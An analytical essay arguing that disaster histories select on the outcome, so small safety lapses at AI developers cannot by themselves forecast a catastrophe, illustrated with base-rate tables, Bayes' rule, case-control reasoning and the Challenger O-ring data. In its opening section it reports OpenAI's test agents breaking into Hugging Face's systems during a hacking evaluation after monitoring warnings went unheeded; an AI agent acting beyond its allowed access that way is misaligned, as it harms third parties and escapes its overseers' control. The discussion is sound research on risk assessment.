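# Do small safety lapses foretell disasters? Selection on the outcome and the case of AI developers

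## The inference from past disasters to AI developers

A safety lapse is a minor, documented failure to meet a safety rule, a commitment or a company's own procedure, with little or no direct harm. Investigators who work back from a large industrial disaster often find several, some of them years old. Writers on artificial intelligence have argued from this finding that the companies building the most advanced AI systems are probably heading for a serious failure, because they have lapses on record too. But the disaster histories behind this forecast cover only companies that failed, and leave out companies that had the same lapses and came to no harm.

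A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Its safety framework is its published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. The clauses typically have an if-then form. For example, if tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the company will hold the model back until certain protections are in place. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, counted 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025, and noted that most risk management in the industry is still voluntary. A framework is easy to follow while no model comes near its limits. It becomes harder to follow at a costly threshold, the point at which keeping the commitment would mean giving up a release, a training run or revenue.

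### How the argument runs

The usual argument is that a company had small lapses and later had a disaster, so AI developers, which now have small lapses, should expect a disaster as well.

Four corporate histories fit the pattern. BP's Texas City refinery had a string of smaller vapour releases before an explosion killed 15 workers there in 2005. Boeing approved a series of modest changes to a piece of flight-control software before two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The Californian utility PG&E kept faulty records of its gas pipelines for decades before one exploded in San Bruno in 2010 and killed eight people. Volkswagen paid a small American settlement in 1974 over undisclosed devices that altered emission controls, four decades before regulators caught it cheating on diesel emissions tests in millions of cars.

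The comparison with AI dates back to at least 2023, when *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* used Ford and Boeing to illustrate how competition contributes to industrial disasters, and warned that AI companies might cut corners in the same way. In *What Boeing's Negligence Reveals About Corporate Incentives* (2024), the Center for AI Policy argued that executives facing a launch date take a shortcut they intend to take only once, but it becomes a habit that shapes the company's culture.

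Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) develop the idea most fully in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. They take the phrase "normalization of deviance" from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. It describes how people repeatedly break a safety norm without consequence until breaking it becomes normal. Engineers had documented erosion in the seals of the shuttle's booster rockets for years. Each safe return made the erosion look more acceptable, until a launch in cold weather killed all seven crew members in January 1986. Barkett and colleagues find the same pattern in the Three Mile Island reactor accident and at Boeing. They argue that frontier developers work under the conditions that produced it: pressure to ship, false assurance from past success, safety information that never reaches decision-makers, and overseers who have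 lost their independence.

The argument gained a case from the AI industry itself in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out long chains of actions without a person approving each one) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of hacking skill. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, reconstruct a 64-day sequence of operational failures, from the first warning signs to the last shutdown. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, considers the breach serious but limited in its immediate consequences, and reports that many people called it a "warning shot". Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, thinks that without more care, such an incident will eventually do large-scale harm.

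In this debate, the word "warning" is used for two different kinds of event. Some warnings are early stages of the accident itself, like the alert OpenAI's monitoring tool raised in June about the same evaluation whose agents attacked Hugging Face in July. A missed procedure in another part of a company, years before, has no such connection to what comes later. The forecast about AI developers depends on these remote lapses being informative, and evidence about alarms during an accident already under way doesn't show that they are.

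### The companies that never enter the sample

Jim Wetherbee, a retired shuttle commander quoted in Aviation Week's *Every Potential Accident Sends Smoke Signals First*, says that "every potential accident gives signals before it becomes an accident". Even if this is always true, it doesn't tell us how many signals are not followed by an accident, which we need to know to forecast accidents from signals.

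Sorting companies by whether they had lapses and whether a costly failure followed gives four groups:

| | Costly failure followed | No costly failure followed |
|---|---|---|
| **Earlier lapses** | Filled by disaster histories: BP, Boeing, PG&E, Volkswagen | Missing |
| **No earlier lapses** | Filled by disaster histories, though with few cases | Missing |

Historians of disasters study the cases in the left-hand column, where a disaster occurred. The lower cell, for disasters without earlier lapses, has few cases but is probably not empty. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) stresses that many accidents happen while everything in a system works as intended, and cites the Chernobyl operators, who insisted to investigators that they had followed procedure. But an inquiry with enough time and legal power will find some broken rule in nearly any large company, which moves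 cases into the upper cell, for disasters preceded by lapses.

Choosing cases because the outcome occurred is called selecting on the outcome. Surfing Complexity's *The perils of outcome-based analysis* illustrates the error with American road deaths. About 32 per cent of them involve drunk drivers and 68 per cent involve sober ones, so someone who read only reports of fatal crashes could conclude that driving sober is twice as dangerous as driving drunk. Correcting the error requires counting the sober journeys on which nobody died. In this example the one-sided sample hides a real danger, so the same flaw in disaster histories is no reason to call lapses harmless. Those histories cannot establish whether lapses are dangerous or not.

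Accident investigators sometimes look for the missing cases, at least among machine parts. *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated*, a web essay from If Anyone Builds It that holds up air safety as a model to AI companies, reproduces part of a report on an engine failure. A fan blade had cracked from fatigue and broken off after 32,636 flight cycles. The investigators also recorded 15 other cracked blades on engines of the same type, found between 2017 and 2019, which had flown about 33,000 cycles on average when inspectors detected the cracks. These cracks, found in time, belong in the upper right-hand cell of the table, and they give engineers some evidence of how long a cracked blade lasts. Nobody keeps a comparable register of companies with safety lapses.

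Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this. They chose their cases for the quality of the records, and they write that the cases "establish how the dynamics operate, not how often they end in failure". They also explain that the right-hand column is hard to fill because intact organisations withhold the kind of documentation that a commission of inquiry makes public. Reading the existing histories more carefully will therefore not fill the gap.

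Testing whether lapses foretell disasters requires a comparison set, meaning a group of companies, some that failed and some that did not, whose lapses are all counted in the same way. The set provides the base rates of lapses and disasters, or how common each is in the whole population. These rates matter because a lapse found at nine companies in ten is much less useful to a forecaster than one found at only one in ten. The count is needed to determine whether a given lapse is a precursor, an event or condition whose presence raises the probability of a later disaster. Writers who introduce a lapse as a "precursor" or an "early warning" assume this without showing it.

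Counts also have to be divided by exposure, which is how much opportunity a company had to fail, such as hours worked, flights flown or capable models run. According to the same essay, American aviation has more than 44,000 flights a day and, over two decades, had about one fatal accident a year, or one per twenty million flight hours. An airline with three planes and no crashes has not shown that it is safer than one with three hundred planes and a single crash. Likewise, a developer that runs few agents with little access to the internet has had less chance to attack anybody's servers than OpenAI had, whatever the quality of its procedures.

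### Accidents and abandoned commitments

A major failure can be a serious accident or the breach of a safety commitment that was expensive to keep. People who worry about AI developers tend to discuss the two kinds together, but these failures come about differently.

In Vaughan's account, the *Challenger* managers sincerely believed that the launch was safe. Barkett and colleagues contrast this with what the literature calls the "amoral calculator", an executive who weighs the burden of following a safety norm against the benefit of violating it, then violates it. An AI developer that breaks a safety promise when a threshold is reached is much closer to the calculator, because the people in charge know what they promised, can see what they would lose by keeping the promise, and choose to break it.

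The four corporate cases mix accidents with deliberate deception. BP and PG&E had explosions. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to get round emission limits that were expensive to meet. Boeing withheld information about the flight-control system from regulators and the aircraft then crashed, so its case includes both. Treating all four as one body of evidence about "corporate failure" averages over different processes.

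The distinction matters in practice at an AI developer. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to a team charged with keeping very advanced AI under control, and the New Yorker later reported, according to Tech Brew, that the team got around 1 to 2 per cent. The shortfall did not directly lead to an accident, but it is better evidence of how the company treats commitments that require scarce hardware than any number of misconfigured test environments. After the Hugging Face breach, by contrast, OpenAI paused training of its latest models while it strengthened safeguards. How much it gave up by pausing is disputed. *Profitable Panic*, a sceptical commentary from AI Central, observes that every commercial product kept running throughout. The same company in the same year could thus count as a failure on one outcome and a partial success on the other.

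Exposure to accidents also differs from exposure to misconduct. The first grows with every hour that a capable agent runs, while the second is the number of times a developer has reached a threshold at which keeping its promises is expensive. If a company has never reached one, its clean record is not evidence of how it would behave. A study of whether minor injuries in mines predict fatal ones is relevant to accidents but not to whether executives keep expensive promises. The reverse is true of research on repeat corporate misconduct.

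Sometimes giving way on a commitment contributes to an accident. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) relays a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had told executives the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. If the report is right, the company put speed ahead of monitoring before the accident. That would be a causal link in one case, but showing that companies that give way on commitments generally have more accidents would require separate evidence.

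### Two expectations about lapses

Many safety researchers expect small lapses to reveal a weak safety culture. They reason that a team that overlooks a missing test will bring the same habits to decisions with far more at stake, so an outsider can treat the lapse as a sample of how the team works. David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches before he left, reasons this way in a letter summarised in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. He argues that a place where recent control failures can happen is not a place to develop systems that might become smarter than people. Researchers writing in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, describe a company drifting from its standards until it passes a tipping point and a major disaster occurs. They support this account with a simulation of the feedback between overconfidence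 and being too big to fail. A simulation can show that the account is internally consistent, but not how often real companies behave like the model.

The opposite view is that lapses are too common to reveal much. Workers routinely depart from written procedure because, as Surfing Complexity argues, they have found ways to get the job done within their constraints, and those ways usually succeed. Some evidence offered for the alarming view fits this one equally well. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found normalized deviance in every industry examined, from rail to healthcare. Kroll and colleagues say that the preconditions of disaster "exist widely" in information technology. If nearly every organisation has these preconditions but few have disasters, the preconditions do little to predict which company will have the next one.

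AI developers report many incidents. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behaviour. AI Central adds that uneventful operation goes unreported because it has no news value. That is a fair complaint, but it concerns AI systems rather than developers, and even a million uneventful sessions would not make a developer's whole record uneventful. The episodes can still be informative when there are many of them. If two companies each have thousands, but one has them at five times the other's rate per hour of operation, the difference could matter a good deal.

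Each expectation can be checked. If lapses reveal a weak culture, companies with more lapses should fail more often than equally exposed companies with fewer. If lapses are merely common, companies that failed should have had about as many as companies that did not. The results could also be mixed, with only some kinds of lapse helping to predict failure.

Barkett and colleagues propose a narrower check for AI developers, which compares successive versions of a company's safety framework. They concede that loosened policies and the departures of safety researchers are equally consistent with normalization and with organisations learning under difficult conditions. But a learning company's revisions should follow new safety information, whereas a drifting company's should follow competitors' moves. The check would help to identify a drifting developer, but estimating how often drift ends in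 a serious failure would also require data on companies that drifted without one.

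## What a sample made up only of disasters can show

Someone who reads twenty disaster histories and finds early lapses in eighteen of them has learned that 90 per cent of those failed companies had lapses. To forecast what will happen to an AI developer with lapses on record, they need to know what percentage of companies with lapses go on to fail. People confuse the two percentages because the wording is so similar. Surfing Complexity describes a hypothetical lottery in which most winners have played their birthdays. Playing a birthday would still almost always lose if, for every winning ticket with the holder's birthday on it, there were 20 million such tickets that lost.

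### The same disasters in three different worlds

Suppose 20 of an industry's 1,000 companies have a serious failure over some period. Investigators examine the histories of all 20 and find earlier lapses at 18. Nobody looks at the other 980, so the share of them with lapses could be almost anything. The table gives the risk of failure if that share was 90, 60 or 30 per cent.

| Share of the 980 unharmed companies that had lapses | 90% | 60% | 30% |
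|---|---|---|---|
| Failures among companies with lapses | 18 of 900 | 18 of 606 | 18 of 312 |
| Risk of failure with a lapse | 2.0% | 3.0% | 5.8% |
| Failures among companies without lapses | 2 of 100 | 2 of 394 | 2 of 688 |
| Risk of failure without a lapse | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

The 20 histories would be identical in every column, so a reader could not tell from them which column describes the industry. If 90 per cent of the unharmed companies also had lapses, knowing about a lapse does not help a forecaster. If only 30 per cent did, a company with a lapse has nearly three times the average risk of 2 per cent, though 294 of the 312 companies with lapses still come to no harm.

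A recorded lapse could even be a sign of lower risk. Well-run companies may write up small lapses that careless ones never notice, so perhaps 95 per cent of the unharmed companies have some on record. The risk of disaster would then be 1.9 per cent for companies with a recorded lapse and 3.9 per cent for those without one.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, isolates the missing number. It is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of failure are the number of companies that fail divided by the number that do not, which here is 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. The likelihood ratio is how many times more common a lapse is among companies that later failed than among those that did not. The rule is then:

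odds of failure given a lapse = overall odds of failure × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the percentage of failed companies that had lapses divided by the percentage of unharmed companies that had them. Disaster histories provide only the first percentage, which here is 90. If 30 per cent of the unharmed companies had lapses, the ratio is 3, and finding lapses at a company raises its odds of failure from 1:49 to 3:49. That is 3 failures in every 52 companies with lapses, or 5.8 per cent, as in the table. Counting companies gives the same result, since 18 of the 20 that failed had lapses, as did 294 of the 980 that did not fail. If 60 per cent of the unharmed companies had lapses, the ratio is 1.5. If 90 per cent had them, the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change.

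For a company with lapses to be more likely than not to fail, fewer than 18 of the 980 unharmed companies could have had any. That is less than 2 per cent, which seems very unlikely for something as ordinary as a broken internal rule. A higher base rate of failure would make the condition easier to meet. If a quarter of all companies failed, the odds of failure would be 1 to 3 before considering lapses, and a likelihood ratio of 3 would make them even. Somebody who thinks that AI developers are in such an industry may well be right to expect a disaster, but most of that expectation comes from the base rate and would be there without any lapses.

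In this example, a clean record changes the odds of failure more than a record with lapses does. Only 10 per cent of the failed companies had no lapses, against 70 per cent of the unharmed ones in the right-hand column. Finding no lapses therefore divides the odds of failure by seven, while finding some multiplies them by three. In the middle column, finding none divides the odds by four and finding some multiplies them by one and a half. A record counts as clean only if somebody has looked for lapses and found none, so a developer whose internal records no outsider has seen does not have a clean record.

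### What political scientists learned about picking cases by outcome

Political scientists argued over this problem around 1990, because much of their work looked for what a few wars, revolutions or economic booms had in common. They call selecting on the outcome "selecting on the dependent variable". Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, objects that a researcher who studies only countries with the outcome collects "only half the information needed". The researcher learns what those countries share, but not whether other countries share it too.

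To show how selecting cases by their outcome can mislead, Geddes tested the conclusions of well-regarded studies on wider samples. Several scholars had studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which all grew fast while their governments kept trade unions weak, and had concluded that repressing labour helps an economy to grow. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982. Among East Asian countries alone, repression accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in growth. In the wider sample, which included slow-growing countries, it accounted for 7 per cent, and more repression went with slightly slower growth. Governments in stagnant countries had repressed labour just as often. Geddes adds that such a simple test cannot prove the theory false, since other factors might be hiding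 a real effect.

The East Asian result shows a less obvious form of the error. Nobody chose those countries for their growth rates, but East Asia grew by an average of 5.2 per cent a year and Africa by 1.0 per cent, so choosing by region had much the same effect as choosing by growth. Choosing disasters for the quality of their records, as Barkett and colleagues did, has a similar effect, since the best records come from disasters. King, Keohane and Verba (1994), in *Determining What to Observe*, a chapter of a widely debated textbook on research design, describe the same problem in studies of American presidents. A researcher who wants to know how far presidents involve themselves in foreign policy may use only the meetings with public records, which leaves out the secret meetings, where the president was probably most involved.

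King and colleagues say, with little qualification, that if every case in a sample has the same outcome, researchers can learn nothing about its causes from the sample alone. They apply this rule to a study by the business scholar Michael Porter, who looked for the sources of competitive advantage in ten nations, most of them already successful in advanced industries. Porter produced interesting hypotheses, but without a comparable study of unsuccessful nations, he could not know whether the conditions he found were just as common among them.

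Studying the chosen cases more closely does not solve this problem, and King and colleagues show that it can make it worse. They imagine three case studies of joint weapons projects that turn up seven plausible reasons for success. A researcher cannot tell from three cases which of the seven reasons mattered, however detailed the descriptions, and each added explanation makes this harder. Disaster histories tend to accumulate explanations in the same way. An account of one accident may list schedule pressure, overconfidence, blocked information and weak oversight as causes, but that case alone cannot show which of them mattered.

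Sometimes the outcome varies within a sample, but not over its full range. A register of industrial accidents might include both minor fires and explosions but leave out every plant that had no accident. According to King and colleagues, estimates from such a sample are usually too small. In their example, a business student wants to know how much accounting courses raise starting salaries, but asks only graduates who started above $100,000. In the full population each course adds about $10,000, but among these high earners it appears to add about $5,000, because a graduate with few courses gets into the sample only if something else has raised the salary. By the same logic, comparing bad accidents with mild ones could make lapses look less important than they are. But estimates can also be too large, as when a researcher studies only places where a cause has a stronger effect than it does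 elsewhere.

A history can also mislead because of where it stops. Geddes discusses an essay by the economist Albert Hirschman, who followed Chilean inflation up to 1961. Inflation had just dropped from 33 per cent to 10 per cent or less, and he argued that rival groups would in time see that pushing up wages and prices against one another was futile. Figures up to 1972 gave no sign that they had. A disaster history always stops at the disaster, so any series of lapses before it looks like a build-up. A history of the company written five years earlier would have listed most of the same lapses without a disaster following them.

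The rule about outcomes that do not vary has an important exception, which applies when researchers already know the normal level of the suspected cause. The American Centers for Disease Control (CDC) investigates cancer clusters, groups of people in one place with the same cancer, by searching their surroundings for a chemical that might have caused it. Everyone in the starting sample is ill, but King and colleagues accept the method as reasonably valid because scientists have plenty of data on normal levels of each chemical. Almost all of these investigations are negative or inconclusive. When one finds a suspect chemical not previously linked to cancer, the CDC usually commissions a study comparing people who were exposed to it with people who were not.

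The same shortcut would work for companies. If a regulator had inspected all 1,000 companies in the industry and found lapses at 312, those 312 would include the 18 known failures, so the risk for a company with lapses would be 18 in 312, or 5.8 per cent. One good survey of how common lapses are could therefore replace investigations of hundreds of unharmed companies, provided that the surveyors counted lapses in the same way and as thoroughly as the disaster investigators had.

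### When failures alone are enough

In *Evidence and Inference in the Comparative Case Study*, Dion (1998) replied to these critics that researchers can sometimes study only the cases where the outcome occurred, depending on the kind of claim they are making. A condition is sufficient for an outcome if the outcome always follows it, and necessary if the outcome never happens without it. To find out whether lapses are sufficient for disaster, we have to look at companies with lapses and see what became of them. To find out whether lapses are necessary, we should look at disasters and check whether each had lapses before it. Companies that never had a disaster have no bearing on whether lapses are necessary, because a necessary condition can be present without the outcome following.

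One body of data can therefore support quite different verdicts. The sociologist Theda Skocpol had argued, from the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions, that foreign military pressure helps to bring revolutions about. Geddes tested this on nine Latin American countries whose social structure met Skocpol's other conditions, and looked for a revolution within 20 years of a serious military defeat:

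| | Revolution | No revolution |
|---|---|---|
| **Defeat in the previous 20 years** | Bolivia 1952 | 7 cases |
| **No such defeat** | Mexico 1910, Nicaragua 1979 | All other periods |

Geddes thinks the seven defeats without a revolution cast doubt on Skocpol's argument. For Dion, if Skocpol meant that a crisis of the state is necessary for revolution, those defeats are irrelevant and the problem cases are Mexico and Nicaragua, which had revolutions without a defeat. Geddes had allowed that another measure of foreign threat might cover those two, but said any such measure would also add dozens of cases in which a country was under threat in a given year and had no revolution. Dion answers that those cases would not count against a necessary condition either.

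That is correct as logic, but a forecaster would worry about the extra dozens. An investigator who widens the definition of a lapse until every disaster has one will find that most healthy companies have one too. Each wider definition makes the claim that lapses precede all disasters safer but less useful for telling companies apart. Dion warns that sceptics will not accept a necessary condition whose definition can be widened without limit.

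A forecaster would also want to compare the rates of revolution with and without a defeat, which neither verdict does. One defeat in eight led to revolution, or 12.5 per cent. Nine countries over about 160 years make roughly 70 periods of 20 years. About 60 of those periods had no such defeat, and two of the 60 had a revolution, or about 3 per cent. With so few revolutions, the difference could easily be due to chance, but it shows that a condition can raise the probability of an outcome without being necessary or sufficient for it. For the same reason, pointing to many companies that had lapses and survived does not refute the idea that lapses are precursors.

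Dion also uses Bayes' rule to work out how many failures it would take to establish a necessary condition. Suppose we start out undecided between two hypotheses: lapses precede every disaster, or lapses precede half of them. A single disaster with earlier lapses raises the probability of the first hypothesis from 50 to 67 per cent. Four in a row raise it to 94 per cent, and five take it past 95. Dion argues from this that case studies with only a handful of cases can be adequate. But if the rival hypothesis is that lapses precede 90 per cent of disasters, it takes nearly thirty disasters with earlier lapses to reach the same level of confidence.

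Lapses preceded the disaster in all four histories, those of BP, Boeing, PG&E and Volkswagen. Suppose we begin 50 per cent confident that lapses precede every disaster. The four cases would raise our confidence to 94 per cent if the rival hypothesis is that lapses precede half of disasters, but only to 60 per cent if the rival is that they precede 90 per cent. The second rival is much more realistic if a determined inquiry can find a broken rule almost anywhere. Even 60 per cent is too high, because writers who want to illustrate the danger of early lapses will naturally pick disasters that had some. Dion insists that researchers choose their cases without regard to the condition they are testing, and observes that Skocpol's choice of France may not have met this standard, since the literature that led to it was already preoccupied with crises of the state. Four cases picked for their lapses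 would show lapses under either hypothesis, so they give us no reason to move from 50 per cent.

In the example of 1,000 companies, two of the 20 failures had no earlier lapse, and even one such case is enough to refute the claim that a lapse is strictly necessary for failure. Dion also considers a looser claim, that the condition is present in, say, 95 per cent of cases. One exception doesn't refute this claim, but distinguishing it from a rival claim of 90 per cent takes about 50 consecutive cases in which the condition is present.

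A condition can be necessary but of no interest. Dion notes that every presidential election takes place in the presence of oxygen, which is necessary for one. Every presidential election also comes after a graduation ceremony somewhere, but graduations are not necessary for elections. Looking only at elections cannot separate these cases, and neither can comparing election years with other years, because oxygen and graduations are present in both. Goertz (2006), in *Assessing the Trivialness, Relevance, and Relative Importance of Necessary or Sufficient Conditions*, later proposed a measure of how trivial a necessary condition is.

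Jim Wetherbee's remark that every potential accident gives signals beforehand is a claim of this type. Accident investigators can test it by studying only accidents, and they may find that it holds. It could still be of little use for forecasting. If the example is changed so that all 20 failed companies and 90 per cent of the others had lapses, the risk for a company with lapses would be 20 in 902, or 2.2 per cent, barely above the average of 2 per cent. We would have learned much only about the 98 companies without lapses, none of which failed.

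### The opposite error, in samples of survivors

Managers who study their own industry have the reverse problem, because the companies they can observe are mostly ones that did not fail. Denrell (2003) argues in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* that this gives people false beliefs about what works. In particular, a risky practice unrelated to performance across all companies can appear to improve performance among the survivors.

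Suppose that 100 companies follow their safety procedures and each earns 5 million dollars a year. Another 100 cut corners. Half of these are lucky and earn 15 million each, while the other half lose 5 million each and go out of business. Average earnings are 5 million in both groups. But an observer who arrives after the bankruptcies sees only careful companies that earn 5 million and corner-cutters that earn 15 million, and will probably conclude that safety procedures are a waste of money.

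In the same invented industry, somebody who read only about the failures, or only about the 50 most profitable companies, would find that every company had cut corners. Denrell came to the idea in much this way, according to Krakovsky (2004), writing for Stanford's business school. At a seminar on people who had founded several companies, the speaker praised their persistence and their talent for winning over sceptics. It struck Denrell that failing spectacularly also requires these qualities, since an entrepreneur who gives up early or persuades nobody cannot lose very much money.

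Denrell's argument may help explain how the habits that Barkett and colleagues describe take hold. A manager at an AI developer can see competitors that shortened their tests and prospered, but cannot see any that the same choice ruined, because they would no longer exist. While no developer has yet had a catastrophic failure, every visible case of cutting corners is one that did not end in catastrophe. This would be true whether the practice was harmless or had just not caused a catastrophe yet. Long survival is not a reliable sign of competence either. In a simple model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), the average skill of those that survive selection can rise at first and later fall.

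Krakovsky reports that companies that fail commercially tend to vanish along with their records. A company that has an explosion, by contrast, gets a commission of inquiry and thousands of pages of testimony, so the companies missing from the evidence on disasters are the ones that avoided them. Adding those companies would not fix everything, because people also describe the same conduct differently once they know how it turned out. In Denrell's example, people call a decision visionary if the outcome is good and reckless if it is bad. A skipped test is likewise likely to be called a lapse after an accident and a sensible simplification in a company that launched on time. Researchers who compare companies would therefore have to decide what counts as a lapse before they know which ones failed.

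### Sampling failures and non-failures separately

King and colleagues recommend choosing cases by the suspected cause wherever possible. A researcher would take some companies with lapses and some without, then see how many in each group fail. This introduces no bias, because it leaves the outcome free to vary. But it is wasteful when failures are rare, which can be a reason to consider outcomes when choosing cases. A researcher who could study only 100 of the 1,000 companies, picked at random, would expect to find two failures and would have about a one-in-eight chance of finding none.

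A case-control study avoids the waste by sampling failures and non-failures separately and comparing their earlier histories. The researcher could take all 20 failures and a random 100 of the 980 unharmed companies. If 30 per cent of the unharmed companies had lapses, about 30 of the 100 will have them:

| | Whole industry | 20 failures and 100 others |
|---|---|---|
| Failed, with lapses | 18 | 18 |
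| Failed, without lapses | 2 | 2 |
| Did not fail, with lapses | 294 | 30 |
| Did not fail, without lapses | 686 | 70 |
| Odds ratio | 21 | 21 |
| Share of companies with lapses that failed | 5.8% | 37.5% |

The odds ratio is the odds of failure with a lapse divided by the odds of failure without one. In the whole industry it is 18/294 divided by 2/686, or 21. In the sample it is 18/30 divided by 2/70, also 21. The two match because sampling about one in ten unharmed companies reduces the 294 and the 686 by the same factor, which cancels. A researcher who sampled only 20 unharmed companies would expect 6 with lapses and 14 without, which also gives 21, though with so few companies chance could change the result a lot.

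Sampling distorts the bottom row. In the sample, 18 of the 48 companies with lapses failed, which looks like a risk of 37.5 per cent. If the researcher had included only 20 unharmed companies, it would be 18 of 24, or 75 per cent. The percentage depends on how many unharmed companies the researcher included, so it does not measure how dangerous lapses are. King and colleagues make the point more generally, calling the design useless for describing the outcome itself.

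To calculate a risk from a case-control study, we need the base rate of failure from another source. The sample gives a likelihood ratio of 3, because 90 per cent of the failures and 30 per cent of the others had lapses. Multiplying that ratio by the true odds of failure, 1 to 49, gives odds of 3 to 49, or a risk of 5.8 per cent. If only one company in 500 failed, the same study would imply a risk of 0.6 per cent for a company with lapses, and if one in ten failed, 25 per cent. There is no settled base rate for AI developers, so we couldn't calculate their risk from even an excellent comparison of their lapses.

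An odds ratio of 21 also sounds more alarming than it should, because it compares companies that have lapses with companies that have none, which are exceptionally safe in this example. The odds of failure triple when a company turns out to have lapses and fall to a seventh when it turns out to have none, and multiplying 3 by 7 gives the ratio of 21. Saying that lapses make failure 21 times as likely would therefore mislead any reader who took the average company as the starting point.

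The cancellation works only if the researcher picks the unharmed companies without regard to their lapses. Suppose those 100 companies came from a list of firms admired in the industry for their safety, and only 10 of them had lapses. The odds ratio would rise to 81. King and colleagues warn that choosing on both the cause and the outcome is dangerous because a researcher can easily bias the result by accident. They also doubt that a case-control study can establish causes by itself, and would follow it with a study that chooses cases by the suspected cause. A forecaster can be somewhat less strict, since a lapse may predict failure without causing it, but still has to allow for exposure. Large companies have more rules to break and more opportunities to fail, which could produce a high odds ratio even if their lapses were unrelated to how well they were run.

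Counting lapses equally well at failed and unharmed companies is harder still, because an investigator with subpoena powers has usually searched the files of the failed companies and nobody has searched the others. In the earlier example, 90 per cent of all companies in the industry had lapses, and a lapse carries no information. If researchers found every lapse at the failed companies but missed the lapses at half of the unharmed companies that had them, they would record lapses at only 45 per cent of unharmed companies. They would then calculate an odds ratio of 11, although the true ratio is 1.

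## What disaster case histories establish

Accident investigators start from a loss and work backwards. They find out what broke, then what allowed it to break, then who might have prevented that, and stop when they have an explanation that satisfies them. This is a good way to learn how one accident happened, but it is also one reason lapse counts at failed and unharmed companies are hard to compare.

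### How far back investigators look

Investigations vary greatly in how deeply they search. *Accident investigation* (Dien, Dechy and Guillaume, 2012) describes how the board that investigated the 2003 loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* went back some 22 years, to the first shuttle launch. After the Texas City explosion, the US Chemical Safety Board studied the refinery's history from before BP's merger with Amoco. The Board had already carried out tens of investigations, but according to Dien and colleagues this was the first to include a thorough analysis of the organisation.

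Ordinary incidents get much less attention than disasters. Dien and colleagues cite a 2001 survey of 49 European organisations, only a fifth of which recommended a specific method of investigation. None mentioned a method for examining the organisation itself.

Searching some companies' records further back than others' can make identical companies look different. Suppose every company in an industry has a 10 per cent chance each year of committing a detectable lapse. A search of two years of records would find at least one lapse at 19 per cent of companies, and a search of 22 years would find at least one at 90 per cent. If investigators search 22 years of records at the failed companies and researchers search two years at the others, lapses will look nearly five times as common among the failures.

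The number of lapses in a case history also depends on where investigators stop. Rasmussen (1991), in *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, argues that finding causes after the fact requires a pragmatic rule for ending the analysis. If a seal failed because a technician fitted the wrong part, an investigator can stop at the technician or go on to the training budget, the executives who cut it and the regulator who let them, adding a lapse to the history with each step.

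Investigators tend to find the kinds of cause they were taught to expect. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel calls this *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, which is also the title of a 2009 study of eight investigation manuals. Every manual contained an accident model, a set of assumptions about how accidents happen and which factors matter, and the causes investigators found reflected those assumptions.

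In 1986 an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency blamed the Chernobyl disaster on operators who had broken the rules. By 1992 the same group gave much more weight to the design of the reactor and its control rods. A list of lapses drawn from the earlier report would mostly contain violations by the operators, while one drawn from the later report would also include failures by the plant's designers. After Chernobyl, "safety culture" became a standard concern in the nuclear industry, so an investigator today is probably more likely to find a weak safety culture than an investigator in 1975 would have been.

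*A method to identify investigative blind spots (MIBS)* (Lundberg, Woltjer and Josefsson, 2022) describes issues that investigators systematically neglect because of work pressure or gaps in their methods. Some lapses therefore never come to light, even at failed companies.

### The flights without damage

The loss of *Challenger* is the best-known case in which people weighed a danger without looking at the occasions when nothing went wrong. The shuttle's two booster rockets consisted of stacked segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. On the night of 27 January 1986, staff from NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, held a three-hour teleconference about whether cold could stop the rings from sealing. The forecast for the next morning's launch was 31°F, just below freezing, and the coldest previous launch had been at 53°F.

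The statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley analysed the decision in a 1989 paper. Cherry reprints its introduction in *Challenger*. They describe a plot of the seven earlier flights on which heat had damaged the O-rings in these joints or hot gas had blown past them. The coldest flight, at 53°F, and the warmest, at 75°F, each had two affected rings. The five in between had one each, so the plot showed no sign that cold made the damage worse. Thiokol told NASA that the temperature data were "not conclusive", and the launch went ahead.

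The plot left out 16 flights with no damage to these joints, because people felt that those flights held no information about temperature. Simonoff (1999) lists all 23, which divide as follows:

| Temperature of the joint at launch | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 0 |
| 66–81°F | 3 | 16 |

All four of the coldest flights had damage, against three of the 19 warmer ones. If the seven damaged flights had been randomly distributed among the 23, the chance of their including the four coldest would have been 1 in 253. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident made the same comparison in 1986 and concluded that damage was almost certain below 65°F. It counted 20 warmer flights because it included the fourth shuttle mission, whose boosters sank before anyone could inspect them.

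The pattern in the plot of seven flights also depended on a single data point. Cherry wonders how people would have read the plot if the flight at 75°F had had one affected ring instead of two. The coldest flight would then have stood out as the worst, and they might have reached the right answer even though they were using the wrong sample.

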